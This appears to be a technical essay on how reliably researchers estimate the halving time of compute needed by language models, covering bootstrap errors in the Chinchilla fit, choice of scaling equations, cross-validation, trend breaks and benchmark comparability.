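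"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated a, the exponent relating optimal model size to training compute, in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The third estimate came from fitting the scaling law itself, and its bootstrap interval was 0.454 to 0.455. This was suspiciously narrow for a few hundred observations, and it excluded the published estimate of 0.46.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the third estimate. Besiroglu and Erdil also co-wrote the halving-time paper. The team did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. This gave them 240 usable models. They drew 4,000 resamples of 240 models each, refit the scaling law to each resample, and found a standard error of 0.018 for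 *a*.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. With a standard error of 0.018, an 80% interval should be about 0.05 wide, around 50 times the published width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower needs about 50², or 2,500, times as much data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

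The original resampling method, though slightly unusual, can't explain a gap this large. Hoffmann and colleagues sampled 80% of their data 100 times. If they did this without replacement, the samples would have overlapped heavily and made the interval about half as wide as an ordinary bootstrap interval. Correcting for that would still leave a factor of about 25 unexplained.

The main cause was an error in the fitting. The code minimized the average prediction error over all the models instead of the total. The same solution minimizes both, but averaging over hundreds of models makes the numbers hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer stops when further improvements are very small, so it stopped too early. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

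The same error affected every bootstrap refit and kept the coefficients close to their starting values, so all the resamples gave nearly the same answer. The bootstrap measured how much the output of a faulty procedure varied.

The estimate was wrong as well. Besiroglu and colleagues got a = 0.513, about three of their standard errors from the original, and a data exponent of 0.366 instead of 0.285. The original coefficients implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones implied about 20, in line with the other two methods. The corrected results were also much less certain. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, they were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

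The study's main advice still holds because it did not depend on the faulty fit alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the results respond to changes in the analysis and confirmed the original guidance on dividing compute.

The halving-time bootstrap shows no sign of the same failure, since its coefficients vary a great deal between resamples. But readers of scaling studies often lack the details they need to check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omit information crucial for reproducing their results.

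Even an optimizer that runs to completion can miss the best fit. Scaling laws often have several combinations of coefficients that fit better than any similar combination, and an optimizer can settle on one that isn't the best overall. The standard remedy is to start the search from many points and keep the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this remedy on four published sets of training runs. To find the true minimum error for comparison, they divided the possible coefficients into regions, calculated the lowest error each region could contain, and discarded regions that couldn't contain the best fit. The standard approach, with 3,125 starting points, ended with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum.

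A nearly perfect fit may still leave the answer uncertain. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest scale in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. A bootstrap normally keeps only one fit per resample, so it can hide this ambiguity.

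For a halving time, this could make the interval either too narrow or too wide. If every refit starts from the same point and reaches the same solution, even though several are good, the draws will be too similar. If the refits jump between solutions, the interval will include numerical noise as well as sampling variation. Refitting each resample from several starting points, and recording the halving times of all the nearly equal fits, would show which is happening. The unstable split between parameter and data efficiency suggests that the halving-time equation does have several good solutions.

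## Choosing the scaling equation

The bootstrap interval does not account for uncertainty about which equation to use. Ho and colleagues evaluated "around 90" specifications before settling on their preferred model. These combined 15 equations with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, so they are not 90 separate checks of the halving time.

### Fifteen equations and six penalties

The 15 equations, numbered as models 1 to 15, all predict loss as the sum of a parameter term and a data term, with no irreducible loss. Models 1 to 11 differ only in whether progress improves the use of parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients can vary between the three benchmarks. Model 13 has separate scaling exponents for transformers, and models 12, 14 and 15 change how time enters the equation. Some equations contain others as special cases. For example, model 10 becomes model 7, the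 preferred model, if efficiency grows at the same rate on every benchmark.

The penalty is a form of regularization, which discourages a fit from following accidental patterns in the data. In the usual form of L1 regularization, the fit minimizes

average squared error + δ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values),

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. Ho and colleagues tried δ = 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. With δ = 0.0025, a coefficient of 0.9 adds about 0.002 to the total, which is noticeable next to an average squared error of around 0.05. A coefficient of 0.03 adds less than 0.0001. The direct pressure is therefore mainly on large constants, though the penalty can also push a small coefficient to zero if it hardly improves the predictions.

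Regularization matters most for flexible equations. Model 11 has 18 coefficients, six for each benchmark. Without a penalty, its average squared error on data left out of the fit is 0.144, and with a penalty of δ = 0.001, it drops to 0.046. Model 7 has ten coefficients, and its error stays between 0.047 and 0.048 at every penalty strength. For most of the equations, the six penalty strengths give nearly the same result. All 90 specifications also use the same language models and recorded perplexities, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 90 independent studies.

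### Scoring the equations on data left out of the fit

An equation with more coefficients can always match the data used to fit it at least as well as a special case of itself. Ho and colleagues therefore compared the equations by leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the loss of the one they had removed. After doing this for every language model in turn, they averaged the squared errors:

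score = (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − L̂ᵢ)².

Here n is the number of language models, Lᵢ is the observed loss of model i, and L̂ᵢ is the loss predicted by the fit that excluded model i. Lower scores are better.

The table gives each equation's lowest score across the six penalties. It includes three equations outside the 15 that Ho and colleagues added for comparison. The last column converts the conference scores into a typical error in perplexity.

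| Equation | Preprint | Conference version | Typical perplexity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 10 (benchmark-specific progress) | 0.0485 | 0.0422 | 23% |
| Model 13 (transformer exponents) | 0.0501 | 0.0438 | 23% |
| Model 7 (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 | 24% |
| Compute only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 | 27% |
| No progress, transformer exponents | 0.0641 | 0.0567 | 27% |
| No progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 | 29% |

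The comparison between the third row and the last is the most informative because their equations differ only in the two time trends. Adding the trends reduces the squared error by about a quarter. This is good evidence that newer language models have lower losses than older ones of the same size, although the trends would also reflect any changes over time in how researchers measure perplexity.

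Ho and colleagues also report that model 7 explains about 91% of the variation in left-out losses (an R² of 0.91). If a score of 0.048 corresponds to 91%, the no-progress score of 0.063 corresponds to about 88%. Model size, dataset size and the choice of benchmark therefore account for nearly all of the explained variation, so the high R² is not strong support for the halving time.

### Why compute alone is not enough

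Since the halving time is about compute, it might seem natural to drop the separate terms for parameters and data and use compute directly:

L = E + K × C^(−a) × e^(−a_year t).

K is a constant, a is the scaling exponent for compute, and a_year is the time trend. The halving time is ln 2 × a/a_year. Ho and colleagues tried this equation and found halving times of about 1 to 5 months, which they considered implausible.

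The compute-only fit gives a short halving time because its estimated exponent, a, is only 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012). At that value, a million times more compute shrinks the compute term by only about 5%. In the preferred model, a thousand times more parameters shrinks the parameter term by 44%, and a thousand times more data shrinks the data term by 19%. Scale therefore accounts for very little improvement in the compute-only fit, and even a small fall in loss is equivalent to a huge increase in compute. This is why a yearly fall of 0.7% to 3.3% in the compute term is enough to give a short halving time.

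Ho and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the compute-only equation. The first is that parameters and data complement each other. A model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens uses the same compute as one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, so the equation predicts the same loss for both, but the one-parameter model would be useless. Less extreme imbalances are common in the dataset. Suppose both exponents in the two-term law are 0.3 and the constants are equal. A model with 10^8 parameters and 10^12 tokens would then have about twice as much reducible loss as one with 10^10 parameters and 10^10 tokens, for the same compute.

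Their second reason is that the two equations fall at different rates when they have the same exponent. If N and D are equal and both have the exponent α, each term falls as N^(−α). Compute is then proportional to N², so C^(−α) falls as N^(−2α), which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The compute-only equation therefore needs a smaller exponent to match the same data.

This argument explains why the exponent is smaller, but it accounts for only a factor of about two. Halving the preferred model's exponents of 0.083 and 0.030 gives 0.04 and 0.015, still several times larger than 0.004. Measurement error may account for some of the rest. Ho and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, where D is the size of the training dataset, so their figure is too low for a model that went through its data many times. The figure also doesn't reflect how well developers balanced parameters and data. Random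 error in an explanatory variable tends to push its coefficient towards zero, and the publication date coefficient can then pick up some of the effect of scale, because date and scale are correlated.

The cross-validation evidence against this equation is weaker than the paper suggests. The preprint and the conference version both describe its predictions as far worse than those of any other equation. In the preprint its score was 0.72, worse than the roughly 0.54 from guessing the average loss every time. The equation can reproduce that guess by setting both a and a_year to zero, so the fit had probably failed. In the conference version its score is 0.055, better than both equations without progress. It still predicts less accurately than model 7, but the main argument against it is theoretical.

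A one-term equation can work well when researchers hold the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse this case. If every model has D = kN and the two exponents are equal, the law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

Only the combined constant in brackets affects the loss, so no amount of data is enough to estimate A and B separately. If the exponents differ slightly, separate estimates are possible in principle but extremely sensitive to noise. The combined equation is then the sensible choice, as long as it isn't used to predict losses at other ratios.

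Kricheli and colleagues tested the importance of varying the ratio of data to model size by training about 1,900 small language models. Equations fitted to designs in which size and data varied more independently were better at predicting left-out models than those fitted to a design with twelve fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. The wide range of ratios in the halving-time data is therefore an advantage for the two-term law, but it helps less than in a controlled experiment because the models in that data also differ in architecture, training methods and date.

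### Adding an irreducible loss

Ho and colleagues checked the effect of leaving out the irreducible loss E by adding a constant for each benchmark to the preferred model. This shortened the median halving time from 6.1 to 5.4 months and shifted the 90% interval from 3.3–11.3 to 2.4–10.8 months. The upper bound changed little, but the drop in the lower bound raised the corresponding efficiency gain from 12-fold to 32-fold per year. In the preprint, adding the constant lengthened the median slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 months, and widened the 95% interval from 4.5–14.3 to 4.2–18.7 months.

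The value of E should have only a modest effect on the estimated halving time. Suppose a typical loss is 3.0 and an analyst raises E from 0 to 1.5. The parameter and data terms must then add up to 1.5 instead of 3.0, so the exponents and the time trends both have to double to produce the same changes in total loss. The halving time depends on their ratio, which stays the same. This reasoning holds for small changes around a typical model. Over a wide range of scales, the two versions of the equation curve differently, so E could matter more when extrapolating to today's largest training runs.

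The check was also weaker than it looks, because the estimated constants were close to zero. In the conference version they were 0.000 for WikiText-103, 0.214 for Penn Treebank and −0.111 for WikiText-2. A negative irreducible loss is impossible because it would require a model to assign probabilities above 1. The interval for the WikiText-2 estimate reaches zero, so the negative value is probably noise, but it confirms that the data contain little information about E. If the L1 penalty also covered these constants, it would have pushed them closer to zero.

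This matters for the dispute over the scaling exponents, which are much smaller here than in controlled experiments. Leaving out E could be one reason, because the remaining terms then have to account for the whole loss, which requires smaller exponents. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding E left the exponents almost unchanged, at 0.085 and 0.028. But E was estimated at about zero, so the new equation was nearly the same as the old one. A more useful test would be to fix E at several plausible positive values and refit the other coefficients.

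### Separate exponents for transformers

Transformers and recurrent networks may improve at different rates as they grow. Model 13 therefore uses one pair of scaling exponents for transformers and another for all other models, but the same time trends for both groups. The growth rate comes from dividing the trends by the exponents, so the model gives a separate halving time for each group.

In the preprint, model 13 scored slightly worse than model 7. In the conference version, model 13 scored better (0.0438 against 0.0468), although the text still says that model 7, the preferred model, outperforms it. A better score would not automatically make model 13 the better choice for measuring progress, because replacing recurrent networks with transformers was one of the main improvements of the period. If the transformer exponents account for part of that gain, the time trends measure only the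 rest of the progress.

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler adjustment, in which using a transformer lowers the whole reducible loss by a fixed percentage. They estimated a reduction of 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. At a budget of 10^25 FLOP, this is equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Most of the other equations gave similar results with the same adjustment, but three gave notably larger gains.

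This fit shows how unpredictable such changes can be. Putting its published coefficients into the halving-time formula gives about 3.4 months, compared with 6.6 months for the preferred model, even though removing the transformer's contribution should make the halving time longer. The drop is mainly due to the data exponent, which fell from 0.030 to 0.018. The shorter halving time is not evidence that progress apart from the transformer was faster than progress overall.

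Exponents may also vary within one architecture. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents a scaling law in which the exponent for data depends on the number of parameters. The researchers chose the formulas by searching for the smallest fitting error. If such a law described the halving-time data, small and large models would have different halving times.

### How much the scores can distinguish

The scores of the better equations are too close to rank the equations reliably. Ho and colleagues do not report standard errors for the scores, but with about 200 language models and roughly normal prediction errors, a score of 0.047 would have a standard error of about 0.005. The difference between two equations' scores is usually more precise, because both equations tend to do badly on the same unusual language models, but a difference of a few thousandths is still weak evidence that one equation is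 better.

The scores also jump between neighbouring values of the penalty δ. Model 10 scores 0.042 with δ = 0.0025 and 0.046 with δ = 0.005, a larger change than the gap between many of the equations. With δ = 0.01 or 0.02, model 7 scores better than model 10. These jumps suggest that the optimizer sometimes converged to a different solution. The test is also somewhat too easy, because when one language model is left out, up to two others from the same paper can remain in the fit. Leaving out whole papers would better test how well an equation fits new research.

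A larger problem is that an equation can predict loss accurately even if its halving time is wrong. Lowering the data exponent from 0.030 to 0.020 cuts the halving time by a third but changes the predicted effect of ten times more data by only about 0.05 in loss. An independent error of that size would raise the score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, and in practice by even less, because the other coefficients would compensate. Cross-validation can reject an equation that ignores progress, but it has little power to distinguish between halving times that differ by a few months.

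Studies of ordinary scaling laws, which have no time trend, have found similar problems. *(Mis)Fitting* refitted scaling laws to three collections of training runs, changing one decision at a time. The results changed with the equation, the range of model sizes, the starting values and the measure of error. For large compute budgets, the best number of tokens per parameter came out below 18 when the fit used only models with at most 18, and above 22 when it used only models with at least 22. An older equation, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, repeatedly gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

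Real training runs can be as ambiguous as Mlodozeniec and Frei's artificial example. For each of their four published collections of runs, they looked for coefficients that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the collection, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimization, and a denser grid of starting points usually reduced it.

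Some input errors are harmless. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changes the constant A but leaves the exponent almost unchanged. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model raises the exponent, because it distorts small models more than large ones. Inconsistent rules for counting parameters are therefore a bigger concern for halving time estimates than a count that is always 10% too high.

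### Why model 7 and not model 10

In the preprint, the two leading equations had almost the same score, 0.0485 for model 10 and 0.0486 for model 7, so Ho and colleagues preferred model 7, the simpler one. After correcting the data, they report about 0.042 for model 10 and 0.048 for model 7, but still describe model 7 as performing "essentially as well". The figure for model 7 matches its score with δ = 0.0025, the strength they used for their core estimate. That setting gave model 7 its best score in the preprint but its worst in the conference version, where δ = 0.005 gives 0.0468.

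Model 7 also fell in the overall ranking. In the preprint, only model 10 had a better score. In the conference version, ten of the other 14 equations score better when each uses its best penalty, although a chart in the same paper places model 7 fifth. The scores are noisy, so the drop is not a strong reason to reject model 7. Switching to the equation with the best score after every correction to the data would risk choosing equations by chance.

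Ho and colleagues give two other reasons for keeping model 7. First, it has fewer coefficients than model 10. They say two fewer, but the published equations imply four, since model 10 has two extra parameter trends and two extra data trends. Second, model 7 gives a single rate of progress. Model 10 gives a separate halving time for each of the three benchmarks, so they would also have had to choose how to combine these into a headline estimate.

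## Choosing how progress over time enters the equation

The preferred model assumes that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate, so a year of progress brings the same percentage gain in 2013 as in 2022. Its halving time is therefore an average over 2012 to 2023, weighted toward years with more published models.

An average growth rate can hide large changes over time. Suppose efficiency grew at a rate of 0.5 per year in the first half of the period and 1.5 in the second. The average rate of 1.0 gives a halving time of 8.3 months, but the halving time was 16.6 months at first and 5.5 months later. Bootstrapping the constant-rate equation would show the uncertainty in the average, but a forecaster in 2023 would have needed the later halving time.

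Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation is poorly suited to detecting short-term speedups and slowdowns, but they tested several other ways of including progress and looked for a single break in the trend.

### Progress in parameters, data or both

Four of the equations keep a constant rate but apply it to different parts of the loss. In this table, P is the parameter term A/N^α_param and Q is the data term B/D^β_data, both before any progress:

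| Model | Predicted loss | Efficiency growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2: data only | P + Q × e^(−β_year t) | β_year/β_data |
| 3: parameters only | P × e^(−α_year t) + Q | α_year/α_param |
| 7: both, with separate trends | P × e^(−α_year t) + Q × e^(−β_year t) | α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data |
| 12: both, with one trend | (P + Q) × e^(−γt) | γ/α_param + γ/β_data |

Models 2 and 3 use the same constants A and B for every benchmark. Models 8 and 9 are the same models with separate constants for each benchmark, so they can be compared directly with model 7. The best cross-validation scores of models 7, 8 and 9 are within 0.001 of each other, so the data give almost no reason to prefer one of them.

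The choice makes little difference to the halving time when models divide compute optimally between parameters and data. Suppose a year of progress lowers the total loss by a small amount Δ. If all of it comes from the data term, the growth rate is Δ/(β_data × Q). If all of it comes from the parameter term, the growth rate is Δ/(α_param × P). These rates are equal when α_param × P = β_data × Q, which is also the condition for dividing compute optimally. For a model with too many parameters for its dataset, P is relatively small, so the parameters-only equation gives a faster rate. Many models in the dataset are far from the optimal balance, so the two equations can give different halving times.

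If progress affects only data, a developer can reach the same loss with less training text but still needs a model of the same size, which takes as much compute to run as before. If progress affects only parameters, the developer can use a smaller model.

Ho and colleagues call model 12 "Hicks-neutral", a term from economics for progress that raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of labour and capital. They describe it as giving parameters and data the same efficiency gain, but the equation instead makes the two loss terms fall at the same rate. With the preferred model's exponents of 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data, this requires data efficiency to grow 2.8 times as fast as parameter efficiency. If both terms fell by 2% a year, effective parameters would grow by about 27% a year and effective data by about 95%, giving a halving time of roughly 9 months.

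### Letting the scaling exponents change

New methods might also change how quickly loss falls as models grow. Model 14 has no ordinary time trends and puts all the progress into the exponents:

L = A × (N/N₀)^−(α_param + α_rate ln Y) + B × (D/D₀)^−(β_data + β_rate ln Y).

Y is the year, N₀ and D₀ are fixed reference sizes, and α_rate and β_rate control how fast the exponents change. Model 15 combines changing exponents with the two time trends of model 7.

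If progress raises an exponent, large models improve more than small ones. Raising the parameter exponent from 0.08 to 0.10 doesn't change the parameter term for a model of the reference size, but lowers it by 4.5% for a model ten times that size and by 17% for one ten thousand times that size. The halving time therefore depends on how much compute a developer uses.

Ho and colleagues judged this effect negligible for three reasons. Model 14 predicted left-out losses about as well as equations that assume no progress. Its fitted values of α_rate and β_rate were very small, around 0.001 to 0.01. In model 15, the ordinary time trends accounted for most of the progress.

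This evidence may be weaker than it looks because of the term ln Y. If Y is the calendar year, as the paper's definition suggests, ln Y rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. A rate of 0.01 would then change an exponent by 0.00005 over the whole period. Raising the parameter exponent by 0.02 would take an α_rate of about 3.7, and keeping the exponent near 0.08 would then require an α_param of about −28. Even at its weakest non-zero strength, the L1 penalty on coefficients that large would add about 0.03 to the quantity the fit minimizes, which is more than better predictions could reduce it.

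The published scores are consistent with this explanation. Without a penalty, model 14 scores 0.051, clearly better than the basic equation without progress, which scores 0.064. With any of the five non-zero penalties, model 14's score worsens to between 0.063 and 0.064. The penalty may therefore have prevented the exponents from changing. If the code instead counts years from a recent starting point, something else must explain the jump in the scores.

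The unpenalized score is still worse than model 7's best score of 0.047, so the data favour ordinary time trends over progress through exponents alone. They provide little evidence for or against a mixture of the two, because model 15 scores 0.046.

### Experiments in which the gain grows with scale

Controlled experiments can test for changing exponents more directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading recurrent network before the transformer. To reach a loss of 5.3, a modern transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP and an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needed 26 times as much.

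The growing gap comes from the slopes of the two scaling laws. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the remaining loss as

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093.

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Extending the same lines from 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP would multiply it by about another 500.

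No single halving time can describe such a change. The next table spreads each gain evenly over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The last row adds estimates for other innovations and extrapolates to the largest training runs of 2023:

| Scale | Efficiency gain | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 50 months |
| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 28 months |
| Largest runs of 2023 (extrapolated) | 6,930× | 10 months |

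Gundlach and colleagues compare their experimental total of 6,930× with the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues and describe the remaining gap as a factor of 3.2. But Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000× for the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Over 11 years, an 8-month halving time would give about 93,000×, which is more than 13 times 6,930×.

Most other innovations helped about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Testing the four improvements one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.4×, but reversing all of them together showed a gain of only 1.3×. Progress in these experiments looks uneven, with many small improvements and a few large ones, which is hard to reconcile with a constant yearly rate.

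Another large change was the correction of how developers divided compute between parameters and data, and its benefit depends on scale in a more complicated way. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, while the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing parameters and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as compute grows, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla approach shrinks and then increases. Neither a constant rate nor a simple change of exponent would reproduce this pattern.

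If efficiency gains grow with scale, measured progress can continue without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that all use the same methods but have growing compute budgets. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, but their advantage over simpler modern transformers stays at 2×, so measured progress is zero. An equation that infers progress from publication date could attribute this effect of growing compute to better methods.

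How much growth in compute inflates the measured rate of progress depends on how often developers update the methods they compare against. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, at close to their current scale. In that case, the inflation would be slight. An estimate that covers 2012 to 2023 is more susceptible to it, because the oldest methods date from when training runs were far smaller.

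The main objection to the experiments is that they were small. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to runs about a million times larger. They also had little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs to guide them, and better settings might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers. But they point out that a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

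The extrapolation is very sensitive to the slopes. In a separate analysis that starts from a total gain of 3,360×, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or halving times of about 15 to 9 months. When they held the constants fixed instead, which also changes the losses at small scales, the total gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

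The 95% intervals for the exponents don't reflect this sensitivity. They are at most ±0.001, while a 25% change in the gap is about 0.0065. Gundlach and colleagues expect training settings, the dataset and the irreducible loss to matter more than the statistical error in the fit.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports larger experiments covering the years after the transformer arrived. Patel and Han trained models with methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions instead of comparing losses. At the largest budget, better datasets gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44×, or a halving time of about 13 months. The experiments don't test the LSTM comparison, but they include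 the improvements in training data that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Progress could also have sped up or slowed down at a particular time. To test this, Ho and colleagues added to model 7 a variable that equals 0 for language models published before a cutoff and 1 for later ones. This let them estimate separate halving times before and after the cutoff. They ran the test with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

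The median halving time was shorter after the cutoff in all five tests, but the difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. They caution that the test has low statistical power, so it could easily miss a real but moderate change.

The test has low power because splitting the data makes an already difficult estimate harder. The dataset has few models from before 2017, so the earlier halving time is especially uncertain. Within each period, progress is also harder to separate from growth in scale because the dates span a narrower range than in the full dataset.

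The 2017 result fits the arrival of the transformer that year, but testing several cutoffs makes a chance finding more likely. Five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% probability of producing at least one false positive. The actual probability is probably lower because the tests share most of their data. This overlap is also a reason to doubt a sharp break in 2017. Moving the cutoff by a year reclassifies only some of the models, so a large and lasting speedup should also have appeared, more weakly, with the 2016 and 2018 cutoffs.

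The test with a 2018 cutoff is still useful. If the transformer had been a single leap followed by slower improvements, the halving time should have been longer after 2018. Ho and colleagues found no such slowdown and, if anything, a slight acceleration.

### A bend in OpenAI's losses

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much the choice of trend can matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR, got their two rates by fitting a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have completed only pre-training), leaving out an unreleased internal model. The slope steepens in February 2026 from about 0.022 to about 0.156 a year. A single straight line would be too steep for the earlier years and too shallow for 2026.

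Both slopes reflect changes in compute as well as in methods, so neither is a halving time. Suppose efficiency improves with an 8-month halving time. Effective compute then grows about 2.8-fold a year if training compute stays constant, and about 14-fold if training compute grows fivefold a year. The yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the natural logarithm of this growth, which is 1.0 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. A lab that resumed fivefold yearly growth in training compute after a pause would therefore see its losses fall about two and a half times as fast, with no change in the halving time.

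Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Commenting on the METR analysis in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this reading, delayed improvements arrived all at once, and OpenAI then used compute it had been unable to exploit. gw is not certain of this but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". If gw is right, the steep slope of 2026 is partly a catch-up and should not continue indefinitely.

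The losses themselves are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the comparison may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so even a small measurement error could greatly change the earlier slope.

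Data from other companies could help separate these explanations, since a delay inside OpenAI should not cause a bend at the same time elsewhere. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time.

### Testing for acceleration in several ways

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test a trend using more than one curve and more than one selection of models. It uses four measures of capability: a general index, an index of mathematical ability, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The researchers compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a possible bend and several that steepen continuously. They fitted each curve to the earlier results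 and scored its predictions for the next six months.

They also prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a new record when released
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily scores that rise gradually from one record to the next

The last method prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. All four methods led to the same main conclusions. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, while a straight line fitted WeirdML best. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering, so the test could have missed a change in its trend.

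Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described the three measures that accelerated, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress had sped up was much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. These results do not give a halving time, because capability also rises with more compute and with post-training.

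The date of a break can depend on which developers the data include. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. The industry-wide trend showed the earlier break because OpenAI's models held most of the records at the time.

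Pooling data from different developers could also hide a break in the efficiency trend. Research groups adopted the transformer at different times, and some kept publishing recurrent networks for years. Even if each group's efficiency jumped suddenly, the combined results could look like steady exponential progress.

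## Adjusting for benchmarks, tokenizers and training data

Analysts have to treat losses from different papers as measurements on one scale, whatever equation they choose. The losses in this dataset come from three benchmarks and from models with different tokenizers, and there are several ways to count the data each model was trained on. Ho and colleagues tested adjustments for some of these differences. Adjusting for vocabulary size moved the median halving time by about half a month in each version of their paper. Changing the definition of training data moved it by up to five months.

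### Why benchmark scores are not comparable

Raw perplexities from different benchmarks are not comparable because both the text and the list of possible tokens differ. The standard version of Penn Treebank has no capital letters or punctuation, and an N stands for every number. It keeps the 10,000 most common words and has a single unknown-word token for all the others. The WikiText benchmarks, which first appeared in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), keep capitals, punctuation and numbers and have larger vocabularies:

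| Benchmark | Training tokens | Vocabulary | Share of unknown words | Loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 10,000 | 4.8% | 9.2 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 33,278 | 2.6% | 10.4 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 267,735 | 0.4% | 12.5 |

The last column is ln V, the loss of a model that gives each of the V entries in the vocabulary the same probability.

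Replacing rare words with an unknown-word token makes a benchmark easier. Suppose a model's loss is 3 when the next token is the unknown-word token, but would be 10 if it had to predict the original word. Replacing 4.8% of the words, as in Penn Treebank, then lowers the average loss by 0.34, while replacing 0.4% lowers it by only 0.03. For the same reason, scores on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 are not interchangeable, even though they share the same 60 test articles.

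These differences could distort the estimated rate of progress because researchers adopted the benchmarks at different times. Papers from before 2016 could not report WikiText scores. Suppose the same model has a loss of 4.0 on Penn Treebank and 3.6 on WikiText-103. If researchers switched from Penn Treebank to WikiText-103, the average loss would fall by 0.4 without any improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers loss by only about 0.1, so the switch would look like nearly four years of progress.

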